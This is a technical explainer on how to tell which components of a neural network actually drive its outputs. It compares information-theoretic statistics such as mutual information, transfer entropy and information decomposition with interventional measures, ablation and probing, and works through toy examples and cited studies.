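# Finding which components drive a neural network's output: information-flow statistics, ablation and attribution

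## What it means for a component to drive an output

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a long series of simple functions. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in those functions (the weights), so an engineer can print every number in a finished network and still have little idea why it gave a particular answer. Much of interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by locating the parts responsible for it. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) discuss a language model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal concept of toxicity, or on a superficial correlate such as the mention of a demographic group. Refusals that depend on the concept are much more likely to carry over safely to new requests. An auditor who looks inside the model to find out which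 it uses will probably find many parts whose activity rises and falls with the refusals, but some of those parts may do nothing to produce them.

Here, a *component* is any part of a network whose activation (the number or list of numbers it produces on a given input) an auditor can record and replace. It can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a feature that another tool has learned to identify. A component *drives* an output if changing its activation, and letting the rest of the network respond, changes the output. Most of the difficulty comes from trying to establish this causal claim from records of the network running without any such change.

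### The network as a causal graph

In a neural network's computation graph, each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another wherever the first node's activation is an input to the function that computes the second. Mueller and colleagues treat this graph as the full causal graph of how inputs become outputs. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) formally define a causal model as a set of variables and, for each variable X, a mechanism that determines its value from the values of the others. A variable Z is a parent of X if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, some change in Z changes X.

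The words "at least one setting" matter because a component can drive an output on some inputs and not on others. Suppose an output is 1 when two neurons are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Changing one neuron then changes the output if the other is 1 and has no effect if the other is 0. A single score for a component is an average over whichever inputs the auditor chose.

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each into a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers that follow in terms of a *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position. Every layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Heads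 and MLPs take their input from the stream by a linear projection and add their output back into it. At any depth, the stream is just the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. The heads within a layer work in parallel, each adding its own term to the sum.

Each layer takes its input from a sum of everything before it, so nearly every earlier component has a possible route to every later one. An auditor can therefore use the architecture to rule out very little except influence that runs backwards. GPT-3 has 96 layers, for example, and the other 95 can all affect the last one. Only the weights determine which of the possible routes matter.

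A component may also have a route to the output without affecting it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase parts of the residual stream by writing the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. If the erasure were complete and nothing in between had used the erased material, changing the earlier component would change the later one's input but not the output. That is why the definition of "drives" lets the rest of the network respond, whereas Geiger and colleagues' definition of a parent holds everything else fixed.

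### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory supplies the usual measures of dependence. The *entropy* of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over the values x that X can take. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q is usually written H(q).

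*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Here H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. A coin toss and a photograph of the result share 1 bit, while two separate tosses share none. Mutual information is zero only if the variables are independent. The formula treats X and Y alike, so it can't be used to tell which one influences the other.

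*Conditional mutual information* is the mutual information that remains, on average, once a third variable Z is known:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(X,Y,Z) − H(Z)

Two photographs of the same fair coin toss share 1 bit of information, but they share none once the result of the toss is known. Conditioning can also increase shared information. If someone tosses two fair coins and writes down only whether they match, the note alone gives no information about either coin, but together with the result of one coin it determines the other.

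All of these quantities need a source of randomness. A trained network normally produces the same activations for the same input (any random choice of the next word comes afterward), so in an audit the randomness comes from sampling inputs from a dataset. The number of bits measured for the same two components can therefore change with the dataset. Theorists sometimes fix the input and treat the weights as random instead. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) does this to calculate the mutual information between two groups of neurons in the same layer, and finds that it is not zero in a network of finite width. It grows with the square of the layer's depth and shrinks with the square of the width. Neurons in the same layer of a plain feedforward network have no connections to each other, so even before training the two groups share information without either affecting the other.

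### Observing a value and setting it

*The Effects of Interventions* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) uses the example of ice cream and crime. Ice cream sales and violent crime rates rise together because both rise in hot weather. Low sales are a reason to expect less crime, since the day is probably cold, but shutting every ice cream shop should not change the crime rate.

The notation distinguishes observing from intervening. P(Y = y | X = x) is the probability of Y = y among the cases where X happened to take the value x. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y = y when somebody sets X to x in every case. Observing leaves the system unchanged, whereas intervening removes every arrow into X from the graph and leaves the remaining mechanisms in place. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, describes the intervention as replacing the line of a program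 that computes X from its parents with X := x. The code an experimenter writes to intervene on a neural network is much like this.

*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an extreme example of how much observational and interventional probabilities can differ. Let U be 1 with probability p, and let X and Y both be exact copies of U, with no arrow between X and Y. Observing X = 1 predicts Y perfectly, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1. Setting X to 1 doesn't affect Y, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is still p.

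More data cannot close the gap between mutual information and causal influence. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, distinguishes concepts that can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables (correlation, regression, conditional independence) from concepts that cannot (influence, effect, confounding). Mutual information belongs to the first group. He argues that every causal conclusion drawn from observation alone depends on some causal assumption that observation cannot test. Epidemiologists often have to rely on such assumptions, but an auditor of a network can mostly avoid them because, as Geiger and colleagues point out, one can measure and manipulate the variables of a deep learning model with perfect precision, unlike those of brains, economies or the weather.

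The basic measurement is then simple. Mueller and colleagues write the *indirect effect* of a component z, on an input x and for some output measure m, as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the value the component takes naturally on that input and z₂ is a value the experimenter substitutes. If the difference is not zero, z drives the output on that input. If it is zero, the experimenter has learned only that this particular substitution made no difference.

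### A small example with a false lead

A system with four variables shows the problem in numbers. S is a fair bit, the toss of a coin. Two components, A and B, each copy S, and each copy has a 10% chance of coming out flipped, independently of the other. The output Y is equal to A. Nothing runs from B to Y. (A trained network has no coins inside it; the flips stand for everything else in the input that affects A and not B, or B and not A.)

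Since Y equals A, and A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, I(A;Y) is the entropy of a fair bit, 1 bit. B and Y disagree when exactly one of the two copies flips, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Knowing B therefore reduces the uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to H(0.18), about 0.68 bit, so I(B;Y) = 1 − H(0.18), about 0.32 bit.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with Y | 1 bit | about 0.32 bit |
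| P(Y = 1) on observing the component at 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| P(Y = 1) on setting the component to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Does changing the component change Y? | always | never |

The 0.32 bit of dependence between B and Y is strong enough that an auditor would easily find it with a few hundred recordings. More recordings would only confirm it, because 0.32 bit is the true value, not a sampling error. If the auditor had also recorded S and conditioned on it, the dependence would vanish, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which variable plays the role of S.

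### Carrying information, being used, and taking input

The example raises three separate questions that auditors tend to treat as one: whether a component carries information about something of interest, whether the network uses the component to produce its output, and which upstream parts the component depends on.

A and B each depend on S and on a separate flip, and neither depends on the other. Each carries 1 − H(0.1), about 0.53 bit, of information about S, and a guess of S from either one would be right nine times in ten. Y depends only on A.

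Researchers usually test for information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from recorded activations. High accuracy shows that the property can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a network takes three numbers i, j and k and has three hidden units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit contributes to the output. A probe would still read i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third.

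Trained networks show the same mismatch. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes in synthetic images, which it did without error. They compared probes with activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one image into a run on another. In the middle layers, probes decoded the total count poorly from the positions containing objects, but replacing one object's activation with its activation from a two-object image changed the prediction from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes decoded the count from those positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching them no longer changed the prediction.

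The final-layer result is partly due to architecture. In the standard design, the classifier takes only a separate summary token as input, so object positions at the very end of the network can no longer affect the output. In the middle layers, the patched component must have carried some information about the count, because the patch transferred it. A linear probe can miss such information because it finds only what a linear formula can extract.

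In language models, the gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs can appear on the inputs an auditor cares about, such as those the model gets wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where a model gave the wrong answer, a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream still recovered the right one 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate.

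Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features that line up with a truthfulness probe also drive a model's answers. They instructed the model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses an activation as a sum of learned features, they ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each one lined up with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing a larger set of 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

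The strong effect of the shared features is unsurprising, because they were selected partly for how sensitive the tested output is to them. When the team ranked features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the contrast narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for those that only the probe favoured. The probe-only features therefore had a weaker effect, but they did have one. Alignment with the probe was still a poor guide to which features mattered. An older remedy for this problem is to remove information and observe the effect. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) shifted attention from whether a property can be extracted to whether it influences the model's behaviour.

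To find out which upstream parts feed B, the auditor has to change something earlier and watch B, because replacing B and watching Y gives no information about what feeds B. In a transformer, the weights also offer a hint. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one. The product, which they call virtual weights, describes how much the later layer takes in of what the earlier one wrote.

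The phrase "information flow" blurs these distinctions further. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, found two meanings for it in neuroscience. It can mean that one area drives another, whatever the signal's content, or it can mean the path that one particular variable, which they call the *message*, takes through the system. Their theory concerns the message and uses only quantities computable from recordings.

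### Three families of method

Dependence statistics measure how much recorded activations vary together. For example, *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Davis, Bhatt and colleagues, 2019) proposes Neural Information Flow, which uses mutual information to quantify the flow between any two neurons. Interventions remove or replace a component's activation and measure how the output changes. Gradient-based attributions estimate that change without intervening, using the derivative of the output with respect to each activation.

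The statistics can be useful even to an auditor who can intervene on a network at will, although B in the example would fail the first intervention test. One reason is that they require far fewer runs of the model. Testing 10,000 components one at a time on 1,000 inputs takes about ten million runs, whereas recording every component takes 1,000 runs, after which each further comparison is arithmetic on stored numbers.

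Many more experiments are needed when components act together. If either of two components can do a job alone, removing one may change nothing, so the auditor has to try removing both. Mueller and colleagues note that n neurons have 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons. Statistical methods face the same number of combinations, and estimating statistics for large groups adds further difficulties. But these methods can produce a shortlist of pairs and small groups to test experimentally.

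Another worry is that replacing part of an activation can put the network in a state that no natural input produces, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows. In the paper's simplest example, the natural activations for a class fill a two-dimensional disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of an activation at (r, 0) from the centre with the second coordinate of one at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The paper also measures departures of this kind in real models for three common intervention techniques.

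A network may respond through pathways that are dormant in normal use when an experimenter pushes its activations outside their usual range. The experimenter may then attribute to a component an effect that it never has on ordinary inputs. Recording activations on natural inputs avoids this problem because it alters nothing in the network. It is hard to tell how often the problem leads to wrong conclusions in real experiments. Grant and colleagues built their examples of harmful departures from the usual range by hand, and they stress that many departures are harmless because later layers are insensitive to the direction of the change.

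## What the mathematics says about information flow and causal influence

Mutual information has no direction. Researchers who study brains or markets have long wanted a directional statistic because they can rarely intervene on those systems. The best-known candidate is *transfer entropy*, introduced by Schreiber in 2000, which uses time order to assign a direction.

### Transfer entropy

Take two processes, X and Y, that each produce a value at every time step. The transfer entropy from X to Y is

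T(X→Y) = I(Y's present ; X's past | Y's past)

The transfer entropy from X to Y is the number of bits by which knowing X's past reduces uncertainty about Y's present when Y's past is already known. Suppose X is a new fair coin toss at every step and Y repeats X one step later. The transfer entropy from X to Y is then 1 bit, and from Y to X it is 0, because nothing predicts the next toss.

The idea goes back to Granger causality, a 1969 method from econometrics. An analyst predicts Y from its own past, then adds X's past and checks whether the variance of the prediction error falls. Transfer entropy replaces the variance with uncertainty in bits, so it also detects nonlinear dependence. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) points out that a third measure, directed information, is essentially a sum of transfer entropies. Directed information therefore has the same faults.

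Layer depth or token position can stand in for time in a transformer. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) uses depth for plain feedforward networks, in which each layer's activations feed the next. A single neuron or attention head exists in only one layer, so it has no earlier value of its own to condition on. The residual stream at a token position has a value after every layer, so its value after layer 6 can be conditioned on its value after layer 5.

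Heads do have a history along the text, because each one produces an output at every token. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who recorded the size of each head's output token by token and treated the result as a time series. This choice has a cost. A head in layer 3 can affect a head in layer 20 at the same token, and a formula that uses only X's past leaves that effect out. In the other direction, when a model reads a fixed text, a head in layer 20 can't affect a head in layer 3 at any token, so a positive transfer entropy from the later head to the earlier one would have to be a false signal. (When the model writes the text itself, each new token comes back in as input, and the route exists.)

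### Where transfer entropy goes wrong

Ay and Polani devised a system in which X and Y each take the value the other had one step earlier. Changing either one changes the other at the next step, so the influence is complete in both directions. But the value Y copies from X was Y's own value two steps earlier. Y's past therefore already determines its present, and X's past adds no information. The same is true with X and Y swapped, so the transfer entropy is zero in both directions.

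Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, call this example "somewhat unfair". If both processes start at the same value, the record is a constant string. Two processes that repeated their own last values instead of each other's would leave the same record, so no statistic could detect the influence from it. They therefore give each copy a small probability ε of being wrong, which makes the data varied enough to distinguish the two cases. The transfer entropy is then H(2ε(1−ε)) − H(ε), while the information that Y receives from X's last value is 1 − H(ε).

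| Chance that a copy comes out wrong | Transfer entropy from X to Y | Information Y receives from X's last value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 bit | 0.53 bit |
| 1% | 0.06 bit | 0.92 bit |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bit | 0.99 bit |

As the copying becomes more reliable, the influence grows but the transfer entropy shrinks. Transfer entropy is no better a measure of influence in a version with continuous values. As the noise falls, the transfer entropy approaches half a bit, while the information Y receives grows without limit.

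The other standard examples use exclusive-or (XOR), an operation on two bits that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In the first example from James and colleagues, X is a fresh coin toss at each step, and Y's next value is the XOR of the current X and the current Y. The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty there is about Y. X's past and Y's past together determine Y's present, but either one alone predicts nothing about it, so the result does not show that one bit moves from X to Y at each step. Transfer entropy assigns the whole bit to X only because the formula conditions on Y's past, and conditioning on X's past instead would assign it to Y's past.

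An auditor using transfer entropy to look for drivers would reach the right conclusion in this system, because X does drive Y: flipping X always flips the next Y. But it would be wrong to interpret the bit as information that X had and Y received.

The second example is a more serious problem for a search. X and Y are now both fresh coin tosses, and a third process, Z, takes the XOR of their last values. Together they determine Z completely, yet the transfer entropy from each of them to Z is zero because every pair of processes is independent. A graph of the system with an edge for each positive transfer entropy would show three unconnected points. Conditional transfer entropy, which conditions on the third process as well as on the target's past, recovers the missing bit of information, but it assigns the whole bit to X or to Y, depending on which of them the analyst conditions on.

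James and colleagues trace both errors to the belief that conditioning on a variable subtracts its influence. Conditioning can remove dependence, as with the two photographs of one coin toss, but it can also create dependence, as with the note recording whether two coins matched.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*Partial information decomposition* is an attempt to separate the things that conditioning mixes. For two sources, X₁ and X₂, and a target Y, it divides the information that the pair carries about the target into four parts. Redundant information (R) is available from either source. Unique information (U₁ or U₂) is available from only one of them, and synergistic information (S) only from both together:

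I(X₁,X₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(X₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂;Y) = R + U₂

Subtracting the third line from the first gives I(X₁;Y|X₂) = U₁ + S. Conditioning on X₂ therefore removes the information about Y that the sources share and adds the information they provide only jointly. If X₁ is the past of one process and X₂ is the target's own past, this sum is the transfer entropy. In the XOR examples, all of the information is synergistic.

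The equations alone don't fix the four parts. Mutual information supplies three known quantities for four unknowns, so somebody has to define one of the parts, and the others follow. A common choice, which Riedl and Rosas describe, is to set the redundancy to the smaller of the two individual values:

R = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

This minimum-mutual-information rule gives a sensible answer for the false lead in the previous section, where Y equals A and B is a noisy version of A. A carries 1 bit about Y, B carries 0.32 bit, and the pair carries 1 bit. The redundancy is 0.32 bit, A's unique information is 0.68 bit, and B has no unique information, so the decomposition shows that B adds nothing to A.

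The result is less convincing for a gate whose output is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1. Each bit alone carries 0.31 bit about the output, and the pair carries 0.81 bit. The rule gives 0.31 bit of redundancy, no unique information, and 0.5 bit of synergy. But one could reasonably argue that independent inputs share no information, so their redundancy should be zero. On that view, the same gate and data give 0.31 bit of unique information for each input and only 0.19 bit of synergy.

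Suppose instead that the target is the pair of bits. The minimum rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although each source determines a different bit of the target. The rule seems plainly wrong in this case, because it compares amounts of information and does not account for whether the two sources are informative about the same thing.

Riedl and Rosas say that the rule is canonical for Gaussian variables but may not suit other cases, where it still gives an upper bound on redundancy. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, each based on its own list of properties that a good definition should have. Some of these properties are mutually incompatible, so no definition can have them all. Riedl and Rosas conclude that analysts have to choose a definition to suit their data and problem, but add that many definitions agree in practical cases. A claim that two heads are "synergistic"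 is therefore incomplete without the definition used. The number of parts also grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources, and the full decomposition becomes intractable at about six sources.

*Modes of InformationFlow* (James, Masante Ayala and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition from cryptography to distinguish three ways in which the past of one variable, X, can help predict the present of another, Y. The flow is *intrinsic* if X's past predicts Y in a way that Y's own past does not, *shared* if either past would give the same prediction, and *synergistic* if the prediction needs both. Time-delayed mutual information adds intrinsic to shared flow, and transfer entropy adds intrinsic to synergistic flow, so neither measure isolates any one of the three.

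James and colleagues separate them using a scenario in which one person sees X's past, a second sees Y's present, and an eavesdropper sees Y's past. They identify intrinsic flow with the rate at which the first two can agree, by talking in public, on a secret key that the eavesdropper can't work out. This rate is hard to calculate, so they use an upper bound, which is the smallest conditional mutual information they can get by scrambling the eavesdropper's observations in any possible way. In the XOR example, completely scrambling Y's past leaves X's past independent of Y's present, so the bound is zero and the whole bit counts as synergistic.

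All of these quantities are still calculated from the joint probabilities of recorded values. If B in the earlier example had been an exact copy of A, the decomposition would have been symmetrical, with 1 bit of redundant information and no unique information from either, even though only A drives Y.

### Prediction and effect as separate quantities

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, agree that transfer entropy doesn't measure causal influence but argue that this isn't a defect. They distinguish *predictive transfer*, which is how much knowing the source helps to predict the target's next state, from *causal effect*, which is how much changing the source would alter that state. Transfer entropy measures predictive transfer. To measure causal effect, they use Ay and Polani's information flow, which involves setting variables to chosen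 values.

They compared the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends on its own last value and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they chose, rule 54, most of the row settles into a regular repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. Theorists of these systems regard gliders as carrying information from one part of the row to another.

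Transfer entropy was high only where gliders passed. It was almost zero in the background, where each cell runs through a repeating sequence, so its own past predicts its next value. But changing a neighbour would still change the cell, and causal flow was about as high in the background as in the gliders, as expected, since every cell follows the same rule. For influence one cell to the right, transfer entropy averaged 0.080 bit and causal flow averaged 0.523 bit.

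The disagreement is useful to someone who wants to know both how the system is wired and where something is happening in it. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend measuring causal flow first, to establish which sources affect the target, then applying transfer entropy only to those sources. This order makes sense because transfer entropy was also positive for cells two places apart, although nothing in this automaton can travel that far in one step.

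Transfer entropy can come close to causal flow when it is conditioned on the right variables. When Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned on all of the cell's other direct inputs and cut its remembered past from sixteen steps to the single step that the rule uses, transfer entropy rose to 0.521 bit, almost the same as the causal flow. With the same other inputs and sixteen steps of history, it was 0.193 bit. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one rule in which each cell has three known inputs, and a component deep in a transformer may have hundreds. The relevant combinations of inputs also have to occur in the data. In Lizier and Prokopenko's example, a short circuit starts a fire only when flammable material is nearby. If nobody has observed the two together without some other cause of fire, transfer entropy can't reveal that short circuits cause fires.

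### Measures built on intervention

Ay and Polani's information flow from A to B, with a set of other variables S held at imposed values, is

I(A→B | do(S)) = Σ p(s) p(a|do(s)) p(b|do(a,s)) log₂ [ p(b|do(a,s)) / Σ p(a′|do(s)) p(b|do(a′,s)) ]

The outer sum is over s, a and b, and the inner sum is over a′, the possible values of A. To calculate information flow, an experimenter fixes S at a value drawn at its natural frequency, notes how often A then takes each of its values, forces A to take those values at the same frequencies, and records B. Information flow is the mutual information between the forced values of A and the responses of B. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2022) shows how close this is to transfer entropy. Both are conditional mutual informations, but transfer entropy uses observed probabilities, while information flow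 uses the probabilities that result from intervening.

With nothing held fixed, the measure gives the right answers for mutual copying (1 bit in each direction) and for the false lead B (0 bits, because forcing B does not change Y). But the right choice of S depends on the system. If Y is the XOR of two independent fair bits, X and Z, the flow from X to Y is 1 bit when Z is held fixed, but 0 when nothing is, because forcing X then leaves Y as random as before. If instead Y equals X, and X is a copy of Z, the flow is 1 bit when nothing is held fixed, but holding Z fixed reduces it to 0, because imposing a value on Z also fixes X.

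Janzing and colleagues start instead from what a measure of causal strength ought to do, and propose five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows could still have generated the observed probabilities.
- If X→Y is the whole graph, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint probabilities of those causes. What lies further upstream, or downstream of Y, is irrelevant.
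- The strength is at least the conditional mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every smaller set within it.

They don't claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five. The first excludes a familiar measure, the average causal effect, which is the difference between P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)). In the XOR system, setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises Y on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half, so the average effect is zero. An auditor who averages signed effects over a dataset can miss a component for the same reason.

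Their own measure treats the arrow from X to Y as a wire. The experimenter cuts the wire and feeds Y's end of it with an independent copy of X, a value drawn at random with the frequencies that X normally has. Everything else stays connected, including X's other wires. The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original probabilities and those after the cut. (Relative entropy is a measure, in bits here, of how far one probability distribution departs from another.) If Z stands for Y's other direct causes, the formula is

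C(X→Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(y|x,z) / Σ p(y|x′,z) p(x′) ]

The inner sum is over the values x′ of the independent copy. The paper illustrates the cut with a vaccine example. Let X be a patient's decision to get vaccinated, Y infection, and Z age, which affects both. Cutting the arrow from X to Y means giving the same number of doses to randomly chosen people, whatever they wanted. The strength of the arrow is the difference this makes to the pattern of infections.

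Suppose Y is the XOR of two independent fair bits, X and Z. Before the cut, X and Z determine Y, so only four combinations of the three bits can occur, each with probability 1/4. After the cut, Y depends on a random bit instead of X, so all eight combinations can occur, each with probability 1/8. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 2 for each of the original four combinations, and the strength is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

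When Y equals X and X copies Z, the only combinations before the cut are all zeros and all ones, with probability 1/2 each. After the cut, X and Z still agree but Y is an independent fair bit, so four combinations have probability 1/4 each. The ratio is again 2, so the strength is again 1 bit. Ordinary mutual information between X and Y is zero in the XOR system, and conditional mutual information given Z is zero in the chain of copies, even though X influences Y in both.

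| System (all bits fair) | I(X;Y) | I(X;Y given Z) | Ay–Polani flow, nothing held fixed | Ay–Polani flow, Z held fixed | Arrow strength X→Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X XOR Z, X and Z independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = X, X copies Z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = X XOR Z, X copies Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is an example from Janzing and colleagues in which every other measure in the table is zero. X always equals Z, so Y, their XOR, is always 0 and shares no information with any other variable. But cutting the connection from X to Y would make Y random.

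A theorem in the same paper explains the pattern. The strength of an arrow equals I(X;Y|Z) plus a second term, which is never negative and measures how much the cut changes the probabilities of Y given Z. If X and Z are independent, the second term is zero. If X is nearly a copy of Z, conditional mutual information shrinks towards zero and the second term accounts for the rest of the strength. Therefore, if Z includes all of Y's other direct causes, conditional mutual information can understate the strength of a direct arrow but never overstate it. If the analysis omits a common driver of X and Y, conditional mutual information can also overstate the strength.

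The joint strength of several arrows can be more or less than the sum of their individual strengths. Suppose three components each copy the same fair bit, and a fourth outputs the majority value of the three. Cutting any one arrow into the fourth component replaces that input with a random bit, but the other two copies still form a majority, so the output doesn't change and each arrow has zero strength. Cutting two arrows makes the output wrong a quarter of the time, which gives a joint strength of 0.42 bit, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. An auditor who tested one arrow at a time would conclude that the output depended on none of them. The joint strength is less than the sum in the last row of the table, where the arrows into Y from X and from Z each have a strength of 1 bit and also have a joint strength of 1 bit.

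The measure suits neural networks in one respect. Calculating it requires knowing how Y would respond to input combinations that never occur in the data, and an auditor can run Y's function on any inputs. Janzing and colleagues produce the independent copy by shuffling X's recorded values across samples, which would take only a few lines of code.

Arrow strength is difficult to apply directly to a neural network because activations are real-valued and computed without randomness. When one continuous variable determines another, their mutual information is infinite, and so is the strength of the arrow between them. The auditor would therefore have to round the values or add noise, and the number of bits would depend on how coarse the rounding was or how much noise was added. The strength of an arrow into Y also doesn't indicate whether Y affects the network's output.

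### Following a message through the network

None of these measures shows what the information is about, which is Venkatesh and colleagues' main objection to Granger causality and related measures. They had earlier shown that, in some networks with feedback, the greater Granger influence can run opposite to the direction the message travels, even with perfect measurements. Their alternative, *M-information flow*, tracks one chosen message, M, from when it enters the system.

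In their model, nodes send values to each other along edges at discrete time steps. A node may also generate random values, and anything it remembers counts as a value sent along an edge to itself. They require any definition of information flow to ensure that if no edge carries information about the message M at some step, no edge carries any later, because a message that has left the system can't come back. Three simple definitions fail to meet this requirement.

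Suppose we say that an edge carries information about a message M if its value and M have positive mutual information. Under this definition, the message can disappear for one step and then return. For example, let node A hold M, a fair bit, and let node C generate an independent fair bit Z. A sends M XOR Z to node B, and C sends Z to B. Each value alone is independent of M, but B can combine them to recover M.

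Conditioning on one other edge solves this problem when there is a single noise bit, since M XOR Z depends on M once Z is known, but it can fail when there are two. If the three edges into B carry M XOR Z₁ XOR Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂, no two of them together give any information about M. Conditioning on all the other edges at once can fail when values are duplicated. Suppose A sends M XOR Z to B by two routes, and C keeps one copy of Z while sending another. Every edge then carries the same value as some other edge, so none adds information to the rest.

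What works is to condition on some of the other edges without deciding in advance which. Edge E carries M-information flow if there is at least one subset of the other edges at the same step, possibly the empty one, for which

I(M ; value on E | values on the subset) > 0

With this definition, if no edge carries flow at some step, then the values at that step, taken together, are independent of M. Later nodes compute only from those values and their own random bits, so they can't recreate the message, and the requirement holds.

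A stronger guarantee is that if the values leaving a node depend on M, an unbroken path of edges with M-information flow leads from the input to that node. If there were no such path, we could draw a boundary around all the nodes that such paths do reach, and no edge crossing it would carry M-information flow. Nodes outside the boundary would receive only independent noise and values that give no information about M, even in combination. Their outputs would then be independent of M, which contradicts the assumption that the original node's outputs depend on M. An auditor who tracks the message this way will therefore find at least one complete path.

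The guarantee assumes that the auditor records every edge, including memory. In a transformer, the residual stream acts as the memory, so an auditor who records only the outputs of heads and MLPs at each layer could miss the message. Searching every subset also takes a lot of computation. Even in a layer with only 12 components, each component has 2,048 subsets of the others to check.

Under this definition, the edge from C to B in the first example carries M-information flow, even though C generated Z by itself and never received the message. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an *orphan* and argue that no observational measure can avoid orphans. Z and M XOR Z are each a fair bit independent of M, and together they determine M. Exchanging them leaves the joint probabilities unchanged, so no statistic computed from those probabilities can flag one without flagging the other. An intervention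 can distinguish them, because changing M while leaving C alone changes M XOR Z but not Z.

In the 2021 paper, Venkatesh and colleagues adapt the measure to neural networks. A neuron sends the same activation along all its outgoing connections, scaled by different weights, so they assign the flow to the neuron. They measure it as the largest conditional mutual information between the neuron's activation and M, given any subset of the other neurons in the layer. For a single connection, they multiply this by the absolute value of the weight, a step they describe as heuristic. Two counterexamples rule out any general guarantee, so they tested the scores in practice by pruning connections in trained networks.

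One is the case from the small network that adds i, j and k, where a neuron carries the message but its outgoing weights are all zero. Its M-information flow can be arbitrarily large, yet removing the neuron doesn't change the output. Multiplying the flow by the weight fixes this case, but it would not help if the weights were large and a later layer cancelled what they delivered. The unbroken-path guarantee doesn't exclude such dead ends, because it means only that a path exists, not that every edge with flow is on one.

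The other counterexample is a gate. M is 0 or 1, and one neuron supplies a variable W that is independent of M. A neuron in the next layer outputs M + W if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. When W is 0, the output equals M. When W is below −1, the output is 0 regardless of M. W adds no information about M to any combination of other neurons in its layer, so its M-information flow is zero. But W determines whether the output depends on M. If M is a fair bit and W is 0 half the time and −2 the other half, the output carries 0.31 bit about M. Deleting the neuron that supplies W fixes W at 0, which raises this to the full 1 bit. Attention heads can work similarly, because the variables that determine which token a head attends to may be independent of the content it copies from that token.

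## How shared inputs and hidden common drivers create false signals

In the running example, B has no effect on the output Y but shares 0.32 bits of information with it, because the bit S feeds both A and B. S is a *common driver*, a variable that feeds two components, making them statistically dependent even when neither affects the other. Every component in a transformer gets its input, directly or indirectly, from the same prompt, so common drivers are everywhere in a language model. When a prompt is in French instead of English, many neurons' activations change together, including those of many neurons that have no effect on one another.

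### Common drivers and their delays

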